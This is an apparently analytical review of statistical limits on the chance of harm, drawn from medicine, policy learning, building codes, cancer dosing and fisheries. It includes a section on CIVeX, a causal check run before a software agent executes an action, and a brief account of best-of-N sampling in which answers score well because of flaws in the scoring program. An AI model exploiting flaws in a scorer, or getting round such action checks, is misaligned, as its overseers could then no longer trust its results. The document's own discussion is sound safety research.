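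The weight needed to meet a limit depends on the assumed correlation. With a weight of 5, the harm rate meets a 10% limit if the correlation is zero, but is 10.9% at a correlation of 0.5 and 11.3% at 1. A weight of 7 meets the limit in all three cases.

Each of these harm rates is for a single monthly decision. If the chance of harm were 8.1% every month and the months were independent, more than 99% of patients would be harmed at least once in five years. The definition also compares only immediate outcomes. If a drug works well this month but leaves the patient worse off next year, the later loss lowers the expected total but doesn't count as harm.

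### Harm that nobody observes

A simulation can test whether an algorithm keeps the harm rate within its limit under stated conditions. But the investigator chooses the correlation between the potential outcomes, which largely determines how much harm there is to prevent. Simulations cannot establish what that correlation is in real patients.

Reanalysing real data doesn't solve this problem. The 3.9% and 2.5% in the conspiracy study are upper bounds calculated from average outcomes. The data are equally consistent with the persuasive conversation harming nobody and with it harming as many people as the bounds allow. If it harmed nobody, the limit gave up 13 good outcomes without preventing any harm.

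Harm can also go unnoticed when it affects something other than the chosen outcome. Wu and colleagues mention the sepsis drug Xigris. In a trial of 1,690 patients, it reduced deaths within 28 days by 6 percentage points, from 31%, but a separate analysis linked it to a 1.5-percentage-point increase in serious bleeding. If survival is the only outcome, a bleed that the patient survives doesn't count towards the limit. Counting it would require an outcome that combines survival and bleeding, and a judgement about how much each matters.

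None of the five works used its rule to decide how to treat new patients. A trial could do this by randomly assigning some clinics to follow a rule with a harm limit and others to follow the same rule without one. Comparing average outcomes would show how much the limit reduces the benefit, but not how many people it protected.

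## Procedures that guard against a worse average, tested on logged data and software agents

A large enough experiment can show whether a policy made the average outcome worse, but not which people it harmed. Computer scientists and economists have built procedures that limit how often a policy with a worse average than the baseline gets adopted (the procedure error rate). With enough data, these procedures would approve the 60/40 intervention.

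The basic rule is to adopt a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its average advantage is above zero. With normally distributed errors, the 95% bound is

lower bound = estimate − 1.645 × standard error

With a flat prior, this test is the same as limiting the probability of a worse average to 5%. The intervention with an estimated effect of +2 and a standard error of 1.5 therefore again fails at 95% confidence and passes at 90%. A policy with a negative effect can pass only if the bound is above the true effect, which happens at most 5% of the time with a valid 95% bound.

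### One candidate and one test

Websites and other automated systems log their actions and the outcomes. An analyst can reweight such a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Suppose a site showed two adverts equally often, and 6% of viewers clicked on advert A and 4% on advert B. A new policy would show A 90% of the time. Each record of A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each record of B a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted click rate is 5.8%, compared with 5% under the old policy.

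When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, their weights are multiplied together. A visitor who saw advert A ten times in a row gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, so a few records can dominate the estimate.

Searching for a good policy also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, as does proposing the best of several interventions, and a search may compare thousands of policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses this by reserving four-fifths of the data for a final test. The algorithm uses the other fifth to choose one candidate, favouring policies it predicts will pass that test. It then calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the reserved data. If the bound is below the required performance, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays.

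They tried three ways of calculating the bound. The first makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needed at least 400 recorded runs to find an improvement in a simulated driving task. The second, a bootstrap, estimates the distribution by resampling the data. It could find improvements with as few as 50 runs, but its error rate can exceed 5% for some distributions. The third, a t-test, fell in between. They observed an error rate below 0.6% in the driving task and no errors in a maze or in an advertising problem that used a large company's data, though the advertising results came from only ten trials.

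The 5% limit applies to each run of the algorithm. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k runs at no more than twice the limit. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to k times the limit. A company that ran the procedure weekly at 5% would have no overall guarantee after 20 weeks, because the bound would reach 100%. The guarantee also assumes that the future resembles the past, but advertisers often retrain their policies daily because conditions change.

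### Letting the user define the harm

The 2015 algorithm counts only poor performance on its own objective as harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user choose another measure. Their algorithms maximise an objective subject to

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a selects from it, and g measures harm, where any value above zero is too much. This is the harm limit with α = δ, applied to the procedure error rate. The probability is only over the data the algorithm might receive, so it doesn't measure how many people a chosen policy will hurt.

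They tested the idea on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, defining harm as an increase in the prevalence of low blood sugar. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its objective penalised it. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. But it protects only against harms that the user has defined.

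### Changes since 2025

Setting data aside is a drawback when data are scarce. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating lower bounds that hold for all the policies at once, then choosing the policy with the highest bound. Each bound is the policy's estimated value minus k standard errors, where k is large enough that, 95% of the time, no policy's estimate is more than k standard errors too high.

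Suppose policies A and B have estimated average effects of 10 and 4, with standard errors of 8 and 2 and independent errors. For two policies, k is 1.95, so A's bound is −5.6, B's is +0.1, and the rule selects B. With ten independent policies, k would be 2.57 and B's bound would fall to −1.1, so the decision-maker would keep the baseline unless another policy passed. The penalty grows more slowly when the policies are similar, because their errors are correlated.

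Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the rule to 14 American social programmes, grouped by the age of the people they serve, using estimates of the benefit per dollar of net government spending. In each group, choosing the highest estimate would put the whole budget into one programme with an imprecise estimate, whereas their rule spreads the money. The winning bound also gives officials a level of benefit they can expect with 95% confidence. *Certified Decisions (2025)* shows that such certificates can give cautious decision-makers a simple rule for whether to adopt a policy, even if they know little statistics.

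Another change is in how the candidate policy is chosen for testing. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) maps the trade-off between a policy's expected gain and its chance of passing a significance test. The policy most likely to pass is close to the existing one, because little of the logged data can be used to evaluate a very different policy. Any increase in expected gain above that policy's level lowers the chance of passing. The 2015 algorithm also accounted for the later test when choosing a candidate, but it didn't show users how much expected gain they were giving up.

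A procedure can also keep the baseline for some cases and change it for others. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, find a set of policies that look almost equally good. Where those policies disagree, the procedure abstains and leaves the case to a safe default or an expert. An older method keeps the existing policy wherever the log has too few examples of an action in a given situation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this older method as a practical alternative, because a formal guarantee would require a lot of data for every combination of situation and action.

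Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use a lower bound to choose how many answers a language model should generate. In "best-of-N" sampling, the model writes N answers and a scoring program picks one. With a larger N, the program has more chances to pick an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring. On a set of school mathematics problems, scores kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall. Their rule chooses the N with the highest lower bound on the improvement over a single answer, and uses a single answer if no bound is positive. The guarantee holds approximately, in large samples.

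### The cost of refusing a good policy

All of these procedures can meet their limit by never changing anything. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, therefore judge a procedure by how often it abstains, given a limit on how often it is wrong. They show that finding some improvement can take less data than finding the best policy. Under certain conditions, showing that an improvement exists takes even less data, which could help someone decide whether to pay for a larger study.

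Abstaining can forgo a large benefit. With a standard error of 1.5, the 95% rule requires an estimate of at least 2.47. An intervention with a true effect of +2.2 fails this test 57% of the time, which loses about 1.26 on average compared with always adopting it. This is roughly the worst case for a good intervention, since smaller effects matter less and larger ones usually pass. The worst case for a harmful intervention is an effect of about −0.6, which passes 2% of the time and loses 0.012 on average. The worst-case average loss from refusing is therefore about 100 times that from acting.

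A rule that adopts anything with a positive estimate has a worst average loss of about 0.26 both from harm and from missed benefit. On this comparison, the 95% rule makes sense for someone who considers a unit of harm about 100 times as bad as a unit of missed benefit. The ratio is the same for any standard error, so more data reduces both losses but leaves the 95% rule just as lopsided. Expecting most proposals to be harmful is another reason to be strict.

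### Errors that more data don't remove

Quadrupling the number of records typically halves the sampling error in an estimate, but any confounding bias stays the same size if the new records come from the same source.

Suppose everyone receives the treatment from Watson and Beckers's hypothetical example, and a health service is considering withdrawing it. Based on the observational study, withdrawal seems to raise the recovery rate by 7 percentage points, but it would actually lower the rate by 28 points.

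| Observational records | Estimated benefit of withdrawal | 95% lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +7 points | −10.8 points | Keep treating |
| 1,000 | +7 points | +1.4 points | Withdraw |
| 100,000 | +7 points | +6.4 points | Withdraw |

The small study leads to the right decision only because it is too imprecise to justify any change.

Reweighting a website's log avoids this problem if the system chose adverts at random and recorded the probabilities, because the log is then a kind of randomised trial. Hospital records seldom meet both conditions. Sawarni and colleagues can estimate the probabilities when nobody recorded them, but must assume the data include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome.

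*Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For each population that could plausibly have produced the records, the method calculates the lowest and highest effects that hidden confounding would allow. Effects that fall within all of these ranges form an inner region, which more records of the same kind are unlikely to remove, while effects that fall within only some of them form an outer band, which more records can shrink.

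If all the remaining effects are on the same side of zero, the decision-maker can act. If the inner region extends to both sides of zero, more of the same data won't settle the question, and the decision-maker needs to measure new variables or run a trial. Otherwise, the next step in the method is to collect more records.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on records of 92,000 families, asking how having more than two children affects whether a mother works. As the sample grew from 1,000 families to all 92,000, the outer band for the probability of working shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. The inner region grew from 0.20–0.87 to 0.14–0.87. It can grow because a larger sample rules out more populations, and the remaining ranges overlap more.

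They then added an instrument, a variable that influences the choice but has no other connection with the outcome. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, and the sexes are essentially random. With this instrument and only 2,000 families, the inner region for the average effect was −0.33 to 0.22, which still included zero. Without the instrument, the region was wider even with 92,000 families, at −0.57 to 0.36.

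The method requires a correct causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which others and where hidden common causes may exist). It also uses neural networks to search for the extreme effects, so the bounds can be wrong if the search misses some.

### Checking an agent's action before it runs

Software agents built on language models can delete files or change databases. Ordinary safeguards check whether a command is well formed and permitted, but not whether it will have the expected effect. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes a program that checks this before each action.

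CIVeX takes a causal graph as input and uses it to determine whether existing data can identify the action's effect, for example by adjusting for the variables that influence both the action and the outcome. If the data can identify the effect, CIVeX calculates a 95% lower bound on it. It executes the action if the bound is at least zero and the cost is acceptable, and rejects it otherwise. If the data can't identify the effect, CIVeX calls for an experiment when the action is cheap and reversible, and abstains when it isn't.

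In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database to make it faster. Busy databases are more likely to have indexes and also respond differently, so CIVeX adjusts for the volume of queries and writes. The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85, and the action goes ahead. If the graph included a hidden common cause of indexing and speed, CIVeX would request an experiment instead.

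Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated cases. In 840 of them, a strong hidden confounder made good actions look harmful and harmful actions look good. The percentages below are shares of all cases under each condition:

| Method | Moderate confounding: harmful / good actions executed | Score | Strong confounding: harmful / good actions executed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0% / 49.7% | 2.90 | 0% / 54.5% | 2.76 |
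| CIVeX | 0% / 29.6% | 2.29 | 0% / 39.4% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% / 20.8% | 2.04 | 0% / 0% | 0.99 |
| Simple check of past results | 0% / 49.7% | 2.90 | 28.3% / 6.9% | −0.27 |
| Refuse everything | 0% / 0% | 1.43 | 0% / 0% | 0.99 |

CIVeX executed no harmful actions and achieved 81% of the best possible score under strong confounding. Refusing every action achieves 36%, because the score rewards correct refusals, so CIVeX closed about 70% of the remaining gap to the best possible score. All of that gain came from the experiments, which the simulation supplied as ideal randomised data.

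Under moderate confounding, CIVeX failed to execute 40% of the good actions, and the simple check did better. The scoring rule would justify more risk. It counts a harmful action as the full size of the effect and a missed opportunity as 0.3 times that size. If good and harmful effects are equally large and the small penalty for acting is ignored, executing an action gives the higher expected score whenever its chance of harm is below 39%.

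None of the 1,890 cases led to a harmful execution, but the cases came from only seven runs of the random generator. If all the cases were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.16%, with 95% confidence. Counting each run as a single observation raises this upper limit to 43%, the figure Rovai recommends for judging how far the result generalises.

Rovai also built the benchmark, and CIVeX received a correct graph for every case in the main test. A separate test changed the graph by marking some measured confounders as hidden. This error makes CIVeX more cautious, so it executed fewer good actions and still no harmful ones. The test didn't try the dangerous error, which is to leave a real hidden confounder out of the graph. CIVeX could then approve withdrawing the treatment in the example above, and its confidence would grow with the number of records.

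CIVeX had mixed results on other data. It executed ten harmful actions in 7,470 cases that combined real data about infants with simulated outcomes. It approved a job-training programme that had raised earnings in a randomised trial, but the data came from that trial, so this didn't test how it handles confounding.

The only real production logs came from an online fashion shop, where the task was to approve items with above-average click rates. CIVeX approved no bad items among the 48, but it must have rejected all of them, because the reported figures imply that 27 were bad and that it judged exactly 27 correctly. A program that refused everything would have done equally well, though Rovai presents CIVeX's score as confirmation that the benchmark result carries over to real logs.

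### Two ways to count harmful approvals

Rovai proves that the probability that CIVeX executes a harmful action is at most 5% if the graph is correct and the confidence bounds are valid. This limits harmful executions as a share of all decisions, including refusals. The paper's abstract states the limit as a share of executed actions, which doesn't follow from the proof.

The two shares can be far apart. Take the earlier procedure that approves 80% of effective treatments and 2% of ineffective ones, when one candidate in ten works. Its mistaken approvals are 18% of all its approvals but only 1.8% of all its decisions, well within a 5% limit. In general,

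harmful share of approvals = harmful approvals as a share of all decisions / share of decisions that are approvals

When a limit caps harmful executions as a share of all decisions, it guarantees less about the executed actions the more often a program refuses. Under moderate confounding, CIVeX executed 29.6% of cases, so a 5% limit would have allowed up to 5/29.6 = 17% of its executions to be harmful, although none were. In the infant data, CIVeX executed about 93% of cases, so the harm rate was nearly the same across all cases (0.134%) as across executions (0.143%). The same applies to the harm-rate limit that Jin and Egami use in conformal policy learning.

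To keep the harmful share of approvals to 5% when approving 30% of cases, a program would have to keep harmful approvals to 1.5% of all decisions. It could instead approve an action only if the probability that the action gives a worse average is at most 5%. If the prior and the causal model are right, no more than 5% of approvals would then be harmful on average. The prior would need updating if the agent began to propose a different mix of good and harmful actions.

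## How limits have been set in practice and how they have performed

Engineers, cancer researchers and fisheries scientists already work with limits on the probability of a bad outcome. Their limits range from one in a million to one in four, partly because they apply to different events over different periods.

| Field | Event | Period | Typical limit | Who chose it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
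| Buildings | The structure fails | One year | 1 in 100,000 | Engineers' committee | Lowest total cost, compared with past practice |
| Cancer dose-finding trials | The next dose is above the highest tolerable one | One dosing decision | 25% | The trial's investigators | Judging how much worse overdosing is than underdosing |
| Fisheries, long-term target | Spawning fish fall below a danger level | Any one year in the long run | 5% | Scientific advisers | Convention |
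| Baltic fisheries, annual catch | Spawning fish fall below a danger level | The following year | 5% | EU ministers and the European Parliament | Political agreement |

### Buildings

JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends these maximum probabilities that a structure will fail in any one year:

| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences (silos, masts) | Moderate consequences (offices, flats) | Large consequences (main bridges, hospitals) |
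|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

JCSS calculated the figures for simple example structures by weighing the cost of extra strength against the expected cost of failure. It reports that the figures are also consistent with calibration studies of how much safety existing codes provide.

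Whether a safety measure is worth buying depends on its cost as well as the risk it removes. In a made-up example, strengthening an office building costs €10,000 and lowers its annual probability of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a reduction of 0.00009. With 2% interest and a 3% chance each year that the building becomes obsolete, saving €1 a year is worth €20 today. The work therefore saves, on average, 0.18% of the cost of a failure (0.00009 × 20), so it pays for itself if a failure would cost more than about €5.6 million. If the work cost €100,000, a failure would have to cost more than about €56 million to justify it.

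To account for deaths, course slides from JCSS (2025) add a minimum investment that depends on how much society is willing to pay to save a life. If the office building's failure would kill 10 people, the €10,000 prevents 0.018 deaths, discounted at the same rate, or one death for every €560,000. A society willing to pay more than that to save a life should require the work even if the owner loses money by it.

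Limits based on cost can give people unequal protection from the same danger. JCSS recommends a looser limit for existing buildings than for new ones because strengthening a finished building usually costs more. It also recommends a looser limit where loads or strengths are highly uncertain, as in earthquakes, because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. Someone who thinks of a safety margin as protection against uncertainty might expect a stricter limit in such cases.

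For lasting damage that doesn't threaten life, JCSS's limits are 10%, 5% or 1% a year, depending on the cost of safety. These are close to the limits that statisticians have tested for medical treatments.

The main alternative to calculating costs is to match past practice. Way, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report that for damage that doesn't threaten safety, the two methods give annual reliability indices that differ by up to 1.6. A difference of that size separates an index of 1.3 (a 10% annual probability of damage) from one of 2.9 (0.2%). They suspect that some assumptions in the cost calculations are inappropriate. Past practice is also an imperfect guide, because rare building failures show that the old rules were safe enough but not whether they were needlessly expensive.

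Vrouwenvelder notes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that most structural codes don't directly address which risks are acceptable. Code writers group structures by the consequences of failure, set a minimum reliability for each class, and translate it into safety factors. Committees can arrive at very different targets. For homes and offices, the European code recommends an annual reliability index of 4.7, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 770,000 per year. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) allows roughly ten times that probability for the same buildings.

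Engineers can calculate whether structures designed to a code are as reliable as intended. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found that structural members designed for most common loads match the reliability indices recommended in the European code. The safety factors chosen by some countries produce members that fall below these indices, including some steel or timber members.

Checking the limits against actual failures is harder. If a country had a million office buildings that just met JCSS's limit, about 10 would be expected to fail each year. The actual number could be much higher without contradicting the calculation, because JCSS's figures, like BSI's, leave out human error. Investigators would have to sort the failures by cause before comparing them with the limit.

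### Doses in cancer trials

Researchers usually use the first trial of a cancer drug in people to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients, such as a third, have a severe reaction. They assume that higher doses are both more effective and more toxic. Escalation with overdose control, a method introduced in 1998, limits the risk of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose. After each patient, a statistical model updates the probability distribution for that dose. The next patient gets the dose that has a chosen probability α, often 25%, of exceeding it.

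The 25% limit applies to uncertainty about an average, like a limit on the probability of a worse average. It doesn't limit the probability of a severe reaction to 25%, since a third of patients have one even at exactly the maximum tolerated dose. It also ignores how far above the maximum a dose might be. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, simulated several possible drugs. Going one dose level too high raised the share of patients with severe reactions from 33% to 84% for one drug, but only to 46% for another.

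### Working out a limit from costs

The method has a simple interpretation in terms of costs. Suppose each milligram above the maximum tolerated dose costs c₁, and each milligram below it costs c₀ because the patient gets less benefit. If p is the probability that the dose is already too high, an extra milligram adds an expected cost of p × c₁ and saves (1 − p) × c₀. The doctor should raise the dose until the two are equal, which happens when

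p = c₀ / (c₀ + c₁)

This value of p is the limit α. Wheeler and colleagues note that a limit of α implies that overdosing is (1 − α)/α times as bad as underdosing by the same amount, so a 25% limit implies that it is three times as bad.

Suppose the current estimate of the maximum tolerated dose is normally distributed, with a mean of 300 milligrams and a standard deviation of 40:

| Cost per milligram too high | Cost per milligram too low | Limit (α) | Dose (mg) |
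|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 273 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 249 |
| 19 | 1 | 5% | 234 |
| 3 | 2 | 40% | 290 |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 273 |

A higher penalty for overdoses tightens the limit and lowers the dose. A higher penalty for underdoses, perhaps because the cancer is growing quickly, loosens the limit and raises the dose. Tripling both penalties changes neither. More data also raise the dose under the same limit. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 40, a 25% limit would allow 293 milligrams.

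The same formula applies to a yes-or-no decision. If an intervention gains b when it goes well and loses h when it does harm, its expected value is positive as long as the probability of harm is below b/(b + h). A 5% limit corresponds to a harm 19 times as large as the benefit. If doing nothing became worse, so that the benefit of acting tripled, the limit would rise to 3/22, or 13.6%.

A limit recalculated in this way for each decision never changes what expected value alone would recommend, because it only restates the weight already given to harm. A limit makes a difference only when someone uses the same number for decisions with different stakes. A hospital that applied 5% to every treatment would be too strict with some and too lenient with others by its own valuation of harm, but its staff could apply the rule without estimating the stakes each time.

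### Overdoses avoided and doses set too low

Wheeler and colleagues compared a fixed 25% limit with several limits that start low and rise to 50% during the trial. They simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten patterns of toxicity. The fixed limit led to the fewest severe reactions on average. But when only six set doses were available, it gave the fewest patients the maximum tolerated dose in eight of the ten patterns. In the other two, the lowest dose was the maximum tolerated one, and the fixed limit gave it to the most patients.

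The fixed limit also made the final recommendation less accurate. If the investigators recommended the dose that the next patient would have received, it tended to be too low. If they used the middle of the probability distribution instead, the recommended dose tended to be too high, and could be well above any dose they had tried. These errors can also affect later patients, who may receive the recommended dose.

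Raising the limit during the trial reduces this problem, but if the limit rises on a fixed schedule, the next patient may get a higher dose just after the previous one has had a severe reaction. This was rare in the simulations, but Wheeler and colleagues consider it a serious ethical problem. They therefore raise the limit only after a patient has had no severe reaction. In a 40-patient trial with a starting limit of 25%, the limit rises by about two percentage points after each such patient, up to a maximum of 50%. This version was about as accurate as the fixed schedules.

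Some evidence suggests that doctors need such protection. Wheeler and colleagues describe a real trial that used a rival statistical method. Both patients given 25 milligrams had severe reactions, yet the model then recommended 40 milligrams for the next patients.

For another design, MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, recommends eliminating a dose only if there is more than a 95% probability that it is too toxic. With a flat prior and a target toxicity rate of 30%, severe reactions in two of three patients would give a probability of 92%, so the dose would stay available. The 95% threshold is for ruling out a dose and the 25% one is for choosing the next patient's dose, so the gap between them doesn't reflect different judgements of how bad an overdose is.

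Doctors have seldom used escalation with overdose control. One review that Wheeler and colleagues cite found it in only 3 of 1,235 cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006, and another found it in 17 trials between 2001 and 2013. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from simulations, where the investigator knows the right dose.

### Two limits on fishing

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the northeast Atlantic. Its procedure closely resembles the harm limit. ICES looks for the rate of fishing that gives the highest long-term catch. If necessary, it then lowers that rate until the quantity of spawning fish has no more than a 5% probability of being below a danger level in any one year. Below this level, the stock may not reproduce well enough to recover. Under its *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as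 precautionary*, ICES has applied this kind of test to all the management plans it has evaluated since 2013.

The 5% limit is less precise than it looks, because scientists define the danger level differently from stock to stock. *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) lists the definitions for four stocks. Two of the levels are 10% and 15% of the quantity of spawning fish that would exist without fishing. Another is the size of the stock in 2020. Stockholm University's *Playing roulette with fish stocks, sustainably* calls such levels "rather arbitrarily set".

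EU law adds a second limit for the Baltic. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* explains that ministers must set each year's catch so that the stock has less than a 5% probability of falling below the danger level. Unlike the long-term limit, this one depends on the stock's present condition, so a fishing rate that is safe for a healthy stock over many decades can be far too high for a depleted one next year.

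Ministers and the European Parliament agreed on the annual limit about ten years ago. According to Stockholm University's *How much risk is reasonable?*, the limit may have seemed politically safe because the stocks were not then close to the danger level. The politicians may also have overestimated how precise the forecasts were.

The limit became hard to apply when the stocks declined. In its advice for 2024, ICES estimated that a catch of about 42,000 tonnes of central Baltic herring would leave a 29% probability of the stock being below the danger level. Even with no fishing, the probability would have been above the 5% limit. Because the limit is absolute, rather than measured against a baseline, no catch could meet it. In such cases, ICES looks for a catch that gives the stock at least an even chance of getting back above the danger level within a year, and advises no fishing if there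 isn't one.

The following year's figures were completely different:

| Central Baltic herring catch in 2025 (tonnes) | Probability of being below the danger level in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 84,879 | 3% |
| 127,318 | 5% |
| 148,932 | 6.3% |
| 276,349 | 17% |

These figures come from an ICES advice sheet. Ministers who followed the 5% limit strictly would have banned fishing in 2024 and allowed a catch of up to 127,000 tonnes in 2025. The stock may have grown, or the earlier estimate may have been too pessimistic. A small change in the limit, from 5% to 3%, would also have cut the 127,000 tonnes by about a third.

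Scientists said the herring catch in the Gulf of Bothnia had to fall by more than 60% in 2026 to meet the limit, and the European Commission proposed a catch that complied. For 2027, The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026) reports that ministers raised the catch limits for sprat by 44% and for central Baltic herring by 71%, and said the new herring limit was still below the scientific advice.

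### How well the fishing limits have worked

Winker and colleagues checked whether the long-term limit holds the risk to 5%. For about three-quarters of the stocks with good data, ICES finds the fishing rate with a program that simulates a simplified stock far into the future. The program omits some of the ways real management goes wrong. In 2026, for example, scientists typically have data up to 2025 and advise on the catch for 2027. If they have overestimated the stock, fishers may take too much for some time before anyone notices.

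Winker and colleagues retested four stocks with a program that includes this delay and the errors in each year's estimate. For three of them, the supposedly safe fishing rate carried a risk of more than 5%.

| Stock | Target fishing rate, usual program | Target fishing rate, retest | Much lower rate | Long-term catch lost at the lower rate | Extra spawning fish at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
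| White anglerfish | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 5% | 77% |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.530 | 0.367 | 0.260 | 5% | 80% |
| Pollack | 0.337 | 0.288 | 0.214 | 4% | 20% |
| Blackspot seabream | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 5% | 50% |

The seabream stock met the 5% limit, but its usual target fishing rate was higher than the one that maximises the catch. The retest is also a simulation, with only one model of each stock, so it can't be used to estimate how often real stocks fall below the danger level. It does show that the risk can exceed the limit even when managers follow the rules, because the program that calculates the risk leaves something out.

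The last three columns show that fishing at roughly half to two-thirds of the usual target would reduce long-term catches by only about 5%, because the catch barely changes near its peak. Fishers would lose more at first, while the stock was growing. SLU's *Current target for sustainable fishing involves unnecessarily high risks* (2025) quotes Cardinale, who argues that ICES should treat the usual target as an upper limit on fishing. A decision-maker who followed this advice would be protected mainly by the lower target and would rely less on the calculated 5% risk.

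The western Baltic cod illustrates a different failure. In 2018 ICES presented a range of catches from 5,867 to 22,238 tonnes. It described the whole range as precautionary but suggested the lowest figure, partly because the forecast relied heavily on fish born in 2016. Ministers chose 9,515 tonnes. Scientists had overestimated the number of fish born in 2016, and the fishery collapsed a few years later. Stockholm University lists it as one of several collapses, along with Kattegat cod and western Baltic herring.

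Fish stocks can decline for reasons other than fishing. ICES (2025) reports that more stocks in the Celtic Seas have fallen below their danger levels even though fishing there has decreased over the past decade. Many of them have produced fewer young fish in recent years. The cod's decline therefore doesn't show that the limit was useless, or that a lower catch would have saved the cod.

Even if the 5% limit were met exactly, about six of the 115 stocks that ICES assesses in detail could be below the danger level in a typical year. Stocks in the same sea often have bad years together, so the number could be well above six in some years and zero in others. A single bad year is therefore weak evidence about whether the true risk is 5% or 10%.

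### Comparing stocks with and without a rule

In *Regulating Biological Resources*, Frank and Oremus (2025) assessed the effect of an American fisheries law by estimating what would have happened without it. Since 1996, when a stock falls below a set threshold, managers have had to adopt a plan to rebuild it, normally within ten years. The plan must have at least a 50% probability of success. This requirement applies once a stock is depleted, whereas the 5% limits are meant to prevent depletion.

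The EU had similar fisheries but no comparable requirement until 2013. Frank and Oremus compared depleted American stocks with depleted European ones between 1990 and 2016. Rebuilding plans increased the quantity of fish by 52% on average relative to the European stocks. They also compared American stocks before and after the 1996 law, and found that depleted stocks kept declining before it but grew afterwards.

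Earlier studies, which had no comparison group, had found that American stocks were growing under the law. Some depleted stocks recover naturally, so growth alone doesn't show that the plans worked. Frank and Oremus also looked for other explanations, and found no sign that the American stocks had better natural growing conditions or that restrictions in America had driven up fishing in Europe. But American fishers turned to healthier stocks in the same region, which would have made those stocks a misleading comparison group.

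They then estimated whether the recovery was worth the lost fishing. Among stocks that managers successfully rebuilt, discounted future revenue was on average at least 20% higher than it would have been without the law, and it was higher for at least 69% of these stocks. The figures exclude stocks that were restricted but didn't recover, so they probably make the law look better than it was for fishers overall. Rebuilding was less successful in New England, where fishers often exceeded their limits.

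This comparison is better evidence about a rule than a count of collapses, but it measures only an average effect, so it can't show which of the rebuilt stocks would have recovered anyway. It also assumes that the European stocks are a good guide to what would have happened in America without the rule. No similar comparison is possible for a limit that every country adopts at the same time.

### Xigris

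The sepsis drug Xigris easily passed one kind of limit but later fell out of use. In its main trial, about 25% of patients given the drug died, compared with about 31% of those not given it. The results looked so favourable that the investigators stopped the trial early, and the FDA approved the drug in 2001.

If the trial's 1,690 patients were split equally between the two groups, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. With a flat prior, the probability that Xigris made average survival worse was 0.3%. With a sceptical prior centred on no effect and a standard deviation of 3 points, it would have been 1.3%. A 5% limit would have allowed the drug in both cases. These calculations don't account for early stopping, which tends to exaggerate a benefit because investigators stop when the results look unusually good.

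The manufacturer withdrew Xigris in 2011. Wu and colleagues attribute this to growing evidence of adverse effects, but the immediate reason was a new trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, in which the drug didn't improve survival.

A 10% limit on the highest possible harm rate would have changed the 2001 decision and kept the drug off the market. Since 25% of patients died while taking it, the drug could have caused the deaths of up to 25%. But this is only weak evidence in the limit's favour, because the same limit would have rejected a drug that reduced deaths from 31% to 11%, as that drug could still have caused the deaths of up to 11%.

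Xigris increased serious bleeding by 1.5 percentage points, so a limit of 1 point on extra bleeding would have excluded the drug and a limit of 2 points would have allowed it. On the original figures, it prevented four deaths for every extra serious bleed, which many patients would have accepted. If the drug had no effect on survival, it caused extra bleeding without any benefit. A limit on bleeding would not have corrected the mistake, which was in the estimate of benefit.

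Ten years of use couldn't show how many people Xigris saved or killed. The later trial was important because only a comparison with similar untreated patients could show the drug's average effect.

### Asking the people at risk

JCSS explains its field's limits by costs, Wheeler and colleagues by clinical judgement, and Stockholm University by political agreement. None of them appeals to surveys of the people at risk, which could provide the relative weights of harm and benefit. For example, an interviewer could describe a drug that improves a patient's chance of survival by 6 percentage points, then raise the stated risk of serious bleeding until the patient refuses the drug. A patient who first refuses at 30% is treating a serious bleed as a fifth as bad as death, since 6/30 = 0.2.

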